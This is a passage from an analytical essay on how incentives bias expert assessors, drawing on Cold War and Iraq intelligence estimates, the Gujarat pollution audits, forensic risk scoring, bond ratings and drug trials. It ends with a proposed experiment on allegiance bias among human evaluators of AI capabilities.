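Budgets alone do not explain the agencies' errors, because most of the error was common to all of them. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests, though they were writing for the CIA, which was a party to the dispute. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was still 146 launchers too high, about three-quarters of the Air Force's error of 196. For mid-1963, the CIA's error was about half the Air Force's. In February 1960, the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 had been within the other agencies' range.

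The State Department's position also fits poorly with the budget explanation. The department had no weapons to buy either, yet in August 1960 it preferred a figure above the CIA's, and in June 1961 it put current Soviet strength at 75 to 125 launchers when the main estimate was 50 to 100. British estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme were more accurate than American ones, but British estimates of shorter-range Soviet missiles were poor for most of the period. Different assumptions may therefore explain the British accuracy on ICBMs better than the lack of a stake in the American budget does.

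Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, reviewed the affair for the CIA in 1968. His paper, in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), attributes the mistake mainly to missing evidence. American agencies could monitor Soviet test flights well, and the tests showed a powerful and reliable missile. But the agencies couldn't see most of the Soviet Union, and they had little experience of building such missiles themselves. They missed a Soviet decision, probably made in 1958, to deploy only a few of these large and awkward missiles while developing a better one.

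The same file also shows pressure to give numbers without enough evidence. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that his colleagues would have preferred not to give numbers. They gave them because the threat was too important to leave out. This pressure could affect an estimate even if nobody asked for a high number, because when assessors have to fill a gap in the evidence with assumptions, those assumptions largely determine the answer.

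The agencies had searched and found nothing, which was itself some evidence. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations in early 1960 and confirmed only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, thought that a force of the forecast size would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and there was little sign of either. According to Stoertz, the estimators reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. This is true, but finding nothing should still have lowered their estimates. Suppose analysts think a large programme is 50% likely, and that it would escape their search 40% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability should fall to about 29%. The Army's intelligence chief made essentially this argument in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, warning that rejecting negative evidence as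 insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

Kaplan attributes the CIA's resistance to a belief, held by almost everyone in American intelligence, that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. A dozen missiles could not do that, so an analyst who reported a dozen also had to give up that belief. He notes that the agencies had earlier forecast 500 Soviet bombers. After CIA economists showed that the factories could not be producing them, the feared number of missiles was also 500.

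The better evidence against the Air Force is its behavior. It kept its own list of suspected launch sites and used it to brief the heads of the other agencies. The technical committee responsible had not seen the supporting data, and its chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to request a written version from his own service. When satellite photographs and a Soviet defector-in-place, Oleg Penkovsky, lowered the main estimate in September 1961, the Air Force cut its figures but kept them far above the other agencies'. One of the four reasons it gave was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive. In August 1960 its forecast for mid-1963 had been 1.75 times the CIA's. In September 1961 it was 2.5 times the middle of the main range, so the proportional disagreement grew as the evidence improved.

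Either a budget motive or a sincere, stubborn belief would produce that. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Air Force benefited from inflated estimates but that its motives are hard to establish. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, privately described the Pentagon officials behind the myth as emotional but patriotic.

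The agencies had also changed what they estimated. Before 1960 they mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and later they estimated how many it probably would. In 1959 the defence secretary told senators that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as America. A year later his successor said that there was no gap, and senators accused the administration of changing how it measured the gap. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Stoertz remembered that the large disagreements between agencies emerged only when the estimates moved on to probable force sizes, which left more room for judgement.

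### Enemy strength in Vietnam, 1967

In the missile case historians have to infer motives from budgets. In Vietnam some of the participants wrote theirs down.

General William Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon was fighting a war of attrition, in which success meant killing or capturing enemy fighters faster than the other side could replace them. The same headquarters was responsible for estimating the enemy's strength. In mid-1967 it put the total at a little under 300,000, including guerrillas, part-time village militia and political organisers as well as regular troops. Westmoreland needed that number to fall, and so did President Johnson, who was trying to persuade the public that the war was going well.

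Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had started checking the military's count against captured documents in 1966. The documents for one province listed about 50,000 guerrillas and militia, while the military had counted fewer than 5,000. He and others at the CIA came to think the national total was around half a million or more. When the agencies began drafting a new estimate for the president in 1967, the CIA wanted to include the higher numbers and the military did not.

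*CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (Ford 1998) describes the cables that followed. In August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, objected to the CIA's figures because the command had been projecting "an image of success" and the press would draw a gloomy conclusion from a sudden increase. In September the CIA sent its director's assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to negotiate. Carver reported that Westmoreland had apparently given what amounted to an order that the total must not exceed 300,000, but he still agreed to terms close to the military's.

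The final estimate, in November 1967, counted 223,000 to 248,000 military personnel. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organisers separately and gave no current number for the village militia. The low ends of the two ranges add up to 298,000.

The military argued that the militia didn't belong in the count because many were old people, women and teenagers without proper weapons, and adding them to regular troops would give a misleading picture of the enemy's fighting strength. This is a reasonable argument about definitions. The CIA replied that the militia laid mines and booby traps, which caused a large share of American casualties. The military's timing is hard to defend, because the command had counted the militia for years and dropped them when new evidence was about to raise the estimate of their number.

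No later count settled who was right. Regular and guerrilla units did most of the fighting in the Tet offensive of January 1968, when Communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam. The offensive was therefore weak evidence about the size of the militia, which had been the biggest dispute, although many people took it as proof that the CIA's figures had been better. The size of the military's error depends on whether the militia should be counted as enemy forces.

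This case still has the strongest evidence of the five that incentives changed the published total. The cables, sent during the dispute, give public relations as a reason for keeping the number down. Some of Westmoreland's former intelligence officers supported the accusation under oath when he sued CBS for libel over a 1982 documentary. Westmoreland maintained that the disagreement had been honest, and he dropped the case in 1985 before the jury decided. The CIA also had a stake because its director wanted an estimate that every agency would sign. An assessor who wants agreement can produce a biased number by compromising with one who has a firm limit.

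CIA analysts had policy preferences of their own. From 1965 to 1970 the agency's economists argued, despite growing signs to the contrary, that North Vietnam was not shipping significant quantities of arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Records that Cambodian officers produced in 1970 proved them wrong. Warner recounts that a later CIA history drew on interviews with the surviving participants, some of whom had believed that the American military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse. The history concluded that policy preferences had reinforced the analysts' existing intellectual biases.

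### Team B, 1976

The missile gap was an overestimate, but by the 1970s critics of the CIA were complaining that it underestimated Soviet deployments. The nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American forecasts had been too low for much longer than the three or so years of the missile gap. President Nixon had made a similar complaint to his intelligence officials in 1969.

The president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a competition between CIA analysts, called Team A, and outsiders who would write a rival assessment with access to the same secret material. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved it in 1976. There were three outside panels, but "Team B" usually refers to the one on Soviet strategic objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

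The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Several of them opposed détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. Pipes and Paul Nitze, one of the panel's advisers, helped to launch a lobby group against it the same autumn. They had little to gain financially from a high estimate, but a low one would have embarrassed them, given their public positions. Team A also had an incentive to defend its previous estimates.

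Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about deterrence as Americans did. It also thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was roughly half that.

Team B's most famous argument was about submarines. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet Navy couldn't find them, and the agencies had no evidence that it had a working system for finding them by means other than sound. Team B found this absence hard to understand, given how much the Soviet Union had spent on the problem, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system without the Americans noticing.

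As in the missile-gap calculation, failing to find a system can only lower the probability that one exists or, if such a system would be perfectly hidden, leave it unchanged. If an assessor treats the lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding, no search can lower their estimate.

Team B's defenders could fairly claim that it meant to make a better version of the argument. Heavy Soviet spending on detection could properly raise the probability of an unusual system, and so could the poor quality of Soviet sonar, which gave the navy a reason to look for alternatives. The Soviet Navy did later turn out to have fitted some submarines with sensors for detecting wakes, but no evidence has emerged that these could reliably locate American missile submarines, which was the capability that mattered.

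Pipes answered the critics in a 1986 *Commentary* article, *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*. He argued that the exercise had been about Soviet intentions, so counting wrong bomber forecasts missed the point, and that Soviet military writing did treat nuclear war as something to win. An exercise of this kind also needs an opposing side, because a panel that shared the CIA's assumptions would not have tested them. The recent underestimates were a good reason to test them.

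The result could be biased even if every member of the panel was sincere. The report confirms that the organisers selected the assessors for their views, which is unusually direct evidence of bias. A Senate committee that reviewed the episode in 1978 criticised the panel's one-sided membership. But there is no evidence that the exercise changed any member's judgement, and the size of the bias in a claim about Soviet aims can't be measured. Readers who knew how the organisers had chosen the panel could treat its report as one side's case, but others might mistake it for an independent second opinion.

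### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

American agencies tracked Iraq's nuclear work through the 1980s for a government that had reasons to welcome a low estimate, since it favoured Iraq in the war with Iran and supported trade with Iraq. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American estimates generally put Iraq five to ten years from a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had inspected Iraq's declared sites and reported no diversion. It depended on the cooperation of the governments it inspected.

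After the war in 1991, IAEA inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme. Iraq had been building electromagnetic separators to enrich uranium, a method the United States had given up after the Second World War and few analysts were looking for. It had also begun a rushed attempt to make one bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb vary, but many put it within a few years. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study, reports that the coalition's target list at the start of the air war included two nuclear sites, and that inspectors later identified more than 20.

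Iraq is a useful test case because the US government's interests changed partway through. By November 1990 President Bush was building support for a war, and he told American troops that people who measured Iraq's nuclear timetable in years might be seriously underestimating the threat. His government now had strong reason to want a high estimate, and its air force needed to know what to bomb. Two months later its target list still had only two nuclear sites. If the agencies had been holding back what they knew because of the earlier friendly policy towards Iraq, the missing sites should have appeared once that policy reversed.

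Concealment and an unexpected technology therefore explain most of the error. An interest may still have influenced how hard the agencies looked in the 1980s, since they couldn't produce evidence at short notice if they hadn't already collected it. This would be the intelligence equivalent of under-elicitation, but there is little direct evidence for it. The IAEA's problem was mainly access, because its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had chosen to declare.

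### The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Twelve years later the agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. Senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons in September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on authorising a war. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, reluctantly agreed, and the agencies delivered the estimate on 1 October, three weeks after the first request.

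The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq judged that the country was producing chemical weapons and had between 100 and 500 tons of agent. It also judged that Iraq had biological weapons and could probably build a nuclear weapon before 2010, or within about a year if it obtained fissile material abroad. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

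President George W. Bush's administration wanted support for removing Saddam Hussein. The agencies wanted to stay useful to it, and critics were already blaming them for failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Warner suggests that senators who opposed the war may have wanted the estimate so they could argue that the policy had run ahead of the intelligence. He offers this as a hypothesis, and his evidence is mostly circumstantial. The senators also had a good reason to ask for the estimate because they were about to vote.

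Official inquiries largely cleared policymakers of directly pressuring analysts. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission reached a similar conclusion in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism.

In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes bullying analysts, which he calls direct politicization, from sending them signals about which answers are welcome and what happens to people who give others. He argues that direct pressure is the wrong thing to look for. In 2002 the signals included repeated questions on the same points. An analyst who has to answer the same question five times will keep looking for evidence on one side of it. Nobody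 has to give an order, so when an inquiry asks analysts whether anyone ordered them to change a judgement, they will say no.

Rovner's best evidence is that the estimates changed although the information had not. Earlier estimates had never put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons, but the new one raised the upper limit to 500, the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war. The agencies also stated for the first time that Iraq definitely had biological weapons. They based their judgement that it could make them without outside help on two sources, a defector with doubtful motives and a journal article. Carnegie Endowment's *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (2003) finds the same pattern in unclassified reports to Congress. From 1998 to 2001 the agencies reported no hard evidence that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons, but the tone of the reports changed sharply in 2002.

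Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, gave Congress an innocent explanation in 2003 of why a judgement could change without new evidence. He said the government had seen the existing evidence "in a dramatic new light" after 11 September. The attacks could justify acting on a smaller chance of danger, but they were no reason to think that Iraq had more chemical weapons than before.

Warner doubts that there was a jump at all. Twelve earlier intelligence papers formed the core of the estimate, and analysts told Senate staff that they could hardly dispute sentences they had already approved. Tenet maintained that the judgements were consistent with those his agency had given the Clinton administration. This weakens the idea that analysts invented a threat in three weeks. It doesn't fully answer Rovner, who dates the pressure to the summer, because text copied from papers written under that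 pressure would still reflect it. A CIA paper of 1 August 2002 already claimed with confidence that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, which seems to have been a minority view among the agencies.

Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists the signs of pressure: the vice president's repeated visits to CIA headquarters, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the rush, the number of dissents, and a separate intelligence office that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon. It concludes that the change in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. That seems right for the estimate as a whole, since the haste and frequent dissent, for instance, could equally have come from a tight deadline and a hard question.

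Robert Jervis, a political scientist who also studied the failure for the CIA, writes in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) that the analysts ignored negative evidence and didn't test alternative explanations, and that political bias and hindsight marred the inquiries. He rejects the crude charge of politicization, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war mostly also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and because the CIA resisted the White House on Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaeda, where the pressure was at least as strong. But he thinks pressure had a subtler effect. Analysts could avoid a painful choice between pleasing policymakers and following professional standards by sincerely coming to believe the answer policymakers wanted.

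The foreign agencies are the closest thing to a control group, though an imperfect one, because services shared reports and could repeat each other's errors. Their assessments suggest that the basic belief in Iraqi weapons would have existed without pressure from Washington. Pressure better explains the certainty, because documents describing the same evidence lost their caveats as the audience grew. According to Rovner, internal documents still reflected the ambiguity of the evidence while papers for policymakers were worded more and more confidently. The CIA's public version, released on 4 October, dropped phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements between agencies. In Britain, staff in the prime minister's office discussed making a similar dossier more persuasive by stressing its secret sources.

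Publication also made the mistake harder to correct. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered. Rovner argues that this was because revising a published estimate would have meant admitting error in public. He also describes a CIA officer who was refused a meeting to discuss contrary reports from a source close to Iraq's foreign minister, and was told that the issue was now "regime change". If accurate, this account is direct evidence of pressure inside the agency, but it concerns the failure to revise the estimate, not how the agencies wrote it.

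### Blame for one error and drift towards the other

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, 2011) describes "accountability ping-pong". An agency that is blamed for missing a threat starts inferring threats from weaker evidence. It then raises a false alarm, gets blamed for that, and becomes cautious again. The agency is protecting itself, so whether it leans towards alarm or caution depends on which mistake critics punished last.

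A simple model shows why this does little for accuracy. Suppose an agency judges whether countries have secret weapons programmes, and its evidence is only moderately good. With a neutral threshold for raising the alarm, it misses 31% of real programmes and wrongly reports 31% of imaginary ones. After a scandal about a missed programme it lowers the threshold until it misses only 7%, and its false alarms rise to 69%. After a scandal about a false alarm it can reverse the two figures. With evidence that separates the two kinds of country twice as well, a neutral threshold would bring both errors down to 16%. (The evidence here follows two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart in the first case and two in the second.)

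The agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and overestimated them in 2002, and the first error seems to have contributed to the second. They had learned that Saddam Hussein could hide a large programme, and the Carnegie Endowment suggests that they later assumed he still had any weapons he couldn't prove he had destroyed. The 500-ton figure, taken from the 1991 stockpile, is consistent with this.

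If blame for the 1991 failure had caused the overestimate, the agencies should have been overestimating throughout the 1990s, when the memory was fresh. Carnegie describes fairly low concern from 1998 to 2001 and a sharp rise in 2002. The 1991 failure was also specifically about nuclear weapons, and Carnegie judges that the agencies' picture of those was generally accurate before 2002. They were already overestimating chemical and biological weapons, which had not been the main failure in 1991. The attacks of 11 September explain the timing better. They too brought blame for a missed threat, so Tetlock and Mellers may be right about the mechanism even if the earlier Iraq failure was not the main cause. But political pressure rose in the same months, and nobody can separate the two effects in a single case.

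Part of the swing may have been learning. An analyst who discovers that a government has hidden one weapons programme should think it more likely to be hiding another. Chance could also have played a part, because if the direction of each error were random, the second error would go the opposite way from the first half the time.

A longer run of cases helps only a little. The missile gap was followed by the underestimates that Wohlstetter complained about, and then by Team B. Tetlock and Mellers would expect this order, but forecasters also often lag behind a trend when it speeds up, as Soviet deployments did in the 1960s. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, described a different incentive during the Vietnam War. He thought that CIA analysts risked great damage from hopeful predictions that proved wrong and very little from gloomy ones. If one kind of error always draws more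 blame, estimates should lean steadily in one direction rather than swing back and forth.

The sequence continued in 2007, when the American agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Warner recounts that President Bush later wondered whether they had tried so hard to avoid repeating the Iraq mistake that they had underestimated Iran. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons work had ended in 2003, although some activities had continued. The 2007 judgement was therefore probably correct on the main point.

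## Experiments on assessors chosen or paid by an interested party

Nobody can test what the Air Force would have estimated in the missile-gap dispute if it had had no budget to defend. Researchers in other fields have come closer to that kind of test, either by giving similar assessors different incentives or by comparing assessors who were paid by different parties to judge the same thing. The assessors in these studies measured factory pollution, judged how dangerous sex offenders were, rated bonds and tested drugs.

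### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors who file false reports can lose their licences, but the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it made little use of them.

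Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half of the plants in a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
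- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

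Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the reading by the auditor, whom the plant paid, with the college's reading of the same pollutant at the same plant.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. In the repeat readings, 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with 56% of the repeat readings.

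The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants. An auditor who invents a figure doesn't know how clean the plant is, so a figure just under the limit can be too high or too low. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples, which suggests that many auditors were inventing figures.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and the average under-reporting of pollution levels by about 70%. Some bias remained. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

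Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. This makes it unlikely that the reforms worked only by bringing in more honest firms. When the researchers also used the repeat readings to allow for differences in actual pollution, the estimate for these firms was less certain (p = 0.12).

The trial can't show what central payment alone would have achieved, because the four reforms were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one of them would have had much effect by itself. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing figures if there had been no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients if auditors had not been assigned at random. These arguments are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

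Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, although the researchers did not randomize the timing, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise. The bonus alone seems too small to explain honest work. The researchers estimate that visiting a plant and sampling its emissions cost about 26,000 rupees, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees. On those averages, an auditor who cared only about that year's income would have earned more by inventing the readings. Auditors were presumably also motivated by fear of losing future work and, once the fee covered the cost of the job, by professional honesty.

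About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (standard error 0.10). The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it.

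Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and two years may be too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who check them. The trial mostly detected made-up numbers, whereas experts who judge danger usually have more room to be biased while believing what they write.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

In some American states, courts can detain sex offenders beyond their sentences if they seem likely to offend again. The prosecution and the defence may each hire an expert, who studies the offender's file and scores the offender on standard instruments. This resembles a dangerous-capability assessment much more closely than measuring waste water does, because the harm lies in the future, the evidence is indirect, and the assessor has to use judgement to turn it into a score. In addition, the prosecution wants a high estimate of danger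 and the defence wants a low one.

Field studies had already found that opposing experts tended to score the same offender in favour of the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that this could happen even if being hired changed nobody's opinion, because lawyers choose experts whose views suit them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) removed that choice in a controlled experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same four offenders' files, and randomly led each to believe that the prosecution or the defence had hired them.

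The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, at which the average prosecution expert would rate an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts would.

The experts scored offenders with two instruments. The PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits scored from 0 to 40, requires clinical judgement about matters such as how a person relates to others. The Static-99R mostly counts facts, such as age and previous convictions. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports a gap of about three points between the two sides on the PCL-R. On the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to RSOL Wisconsin's commentary on the experiment, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013).

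The PCL-R scores showed a clear effect for three offenders. The commentary reports that, for those three, more than a quarter of the pairs of opposing experts were over six points apart in the expected direction. It adds that chance should produce a gap this large only 2% of the time, which seems too low because both scores in a pair contain error. If each score has a typical error of three points, chance alone would produce such a gap about 8% of the time, and a steady three-point difference between the sides would raise that to about 24%. The results could therefore mean that nearly all the experts leaned slightly towards their side, or that some leaned strongly and others not at all.

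The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much of the gap came from each side. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the deception also included a slightly slanted briefing from a lawyer, so the experts may have been responding to the briefing as well as to the employer. The briefing makes the cause harder to identify, but it also makes the setting more realistic, since principals often brief the people they hire.

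In follow-up surveys, many of the experts accepted that allegiance affects their profession but didn't think it affected them. Pacific Standard reports that they remained unconvinced even after the researchers sent them their scores for comparison. An assessor's sincere claim to be impartial is therefore weak evidence of impartiality.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had hired them. The three groups rated the child's credibility similarly, but the defence group put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than the alleged victim's group did.

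This was a weaker test than the earlier one. Participants worked online for vouchers worth €5 or €7, and more than half were still studying, so they had little at stake. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier teams that tried to produce allegiance with letters from the two sides. Only one succeeded, so the effect evidently doesn't always occur. The shift in emphasis could still matter in court or in a written assessment, because people may form a view from the evidence the expert chose to stress.

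### Bond ratings and drug trials

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, which created a natural experiment.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

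Using Moody's as a benchmark removes the effect of anything that changed both agencies' ratings equally, such as a recession, but not the effect of a change at S&P alone. S&P could have revised its methods for weak borrowers in the same year, though that would not explain why bonds with higher expected fees also got better ratings. The comparison also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying, and checking that would require comparing the ratings with later defaults.

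Investors can also benefit from high ratings. The working paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets them buy a high-yielding bond and hold less capital against it. Charging the people who use an assessment, instead of the company being assessed, may therefore replace one conflict of interest with another.

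Drug research offers many more cases but weaker control, because nobody randomly assigns sponsors to trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. It found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to conclude that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

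The most important confounder is that companies may sponsor trials mainly of products that already look promising, which would produce more good results without any bias. Another of the review's findings partly avoids this problem because it compares a study's conclusions with that study's own results, and a product's merits can't easily explain why researchers would overstate their own data. Conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). But this estimate comes from only six papers, and its upper limit is close to 1, the value that would mean no difference.

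Lundh and colleagues also found that standard checks for bias did not explain the more favourable results. These checks cover, for example, whether researchers randomized patients properly and kept them unaware of which treatment they got. A trial can pass all of them and still compare a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways funding could bias results, including how researchers frame the question and which results they publish. It also quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, as calling the evidence that funding causes bias "definitive". The evidence for an association is strong, but the evidence for causation is not definitive.

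The ratio of 1.27 describes how often sponsors get a favourable answer, but doesn't measure how far sponsorship shifts a drug's estimated benefit. Nineteen of the papers examined the size of the effect, but according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, the reviewers couldn't combine them because the papers reported their data differently and their results varied.

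### What made the bias stronger or weaker

In Gujarat, a plant could look for an auditor with a reputation for leniency, but assessors also choose which work to accept. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about the death penalty. Its strongest opponents were more willing to work for the defence, but also more likely to turn down death-penalty cases whoever was hiring. Its supporters were more willing to take such cases from either side. A court that picked at random from the willing experts would therefore draw on a group that favoured the death penalty more than the profession does. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rules against AI companies shopping for auditors, partly to take the choice away from the client. Random assignment also does this, but it can't correct a pool skewed by which assessors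 are willing to take the work.

The prospect of future business also seems to increase bias. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams inside a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so closeness to the sale may matter as well as who pays the agency. Repeat business can also reward accuracy if enough clients want it. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more.

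The forensic experts differed more on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R, most likely because the PCL-R leaves more room for judgement, although the experiment compared only two instruments, which differ in other ways too. Otzipka and Volbert describe a study by McAuliff and Arter in which allegiance appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Structured scoring leaves experts less room for judgement, but they regain some when they explain what the score means, so two experts who agree on every item can still give a court quite different impressions of the danger. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts by Chevalier and colleagues. Experts who usually worked for the defence were more likely to report the score in ways that conveyed the lowest risk, for instance by comparing the offender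 with a group that had a low rate of reoffending.

Using a precise measure doesn't prevent false reporting if nobody repeats the measurements. Although particulate readings left little room for interpretation, auditors in Gujarat could invent them because the regulator wasn't checking.

Asking assessors to reason more carefully has had disappointing results. Otzipka and Volbert told half their participants to use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The user lists every plausible explanation, makes a grid showing how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Participants who did this were no more balanced in the evidence they stressed than those who followed the usual German procedure. That procedure already requires experts to consider alternatives, so the study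 compared two careful methods. But an earlier team had also failed to reduce allegiance by telling people to consider evidence on both sides or by giving them alternative scenarios.

The reforms in Gujarat had a much larger effect, perhaps because the auditors knew they were reporting false readings. Someone who invents a reading can stop once it is likely to be checked, but an expert who sincerely reads a file in the client's favour isn't aware of a bias to correct. A second expert who doesn't know which side is paying could still expose the disagreement, although averaging the two experts' scores would keep part of the bias.

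The assessors in these studies did not evaluate AI systems, so the size of any similar effect among AI evaluators is unknown. The forensic design would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could tell some evaluators that the developer had hired them and others that a government agency worried about attacks had hired them, then give everyone the same test logs and ask for the probability that a model crosses a capability threshold. A third group working for a neutral client would provide the baseline that the forensic experiment lacked. The researchers would need about 23 evaluators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.85 standard deviations between any two groups, and nearly 90 in each to detect an effect half that size. Finding that many could be hard in such a small profession.

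## Developers' capability reports compared with outside measurements

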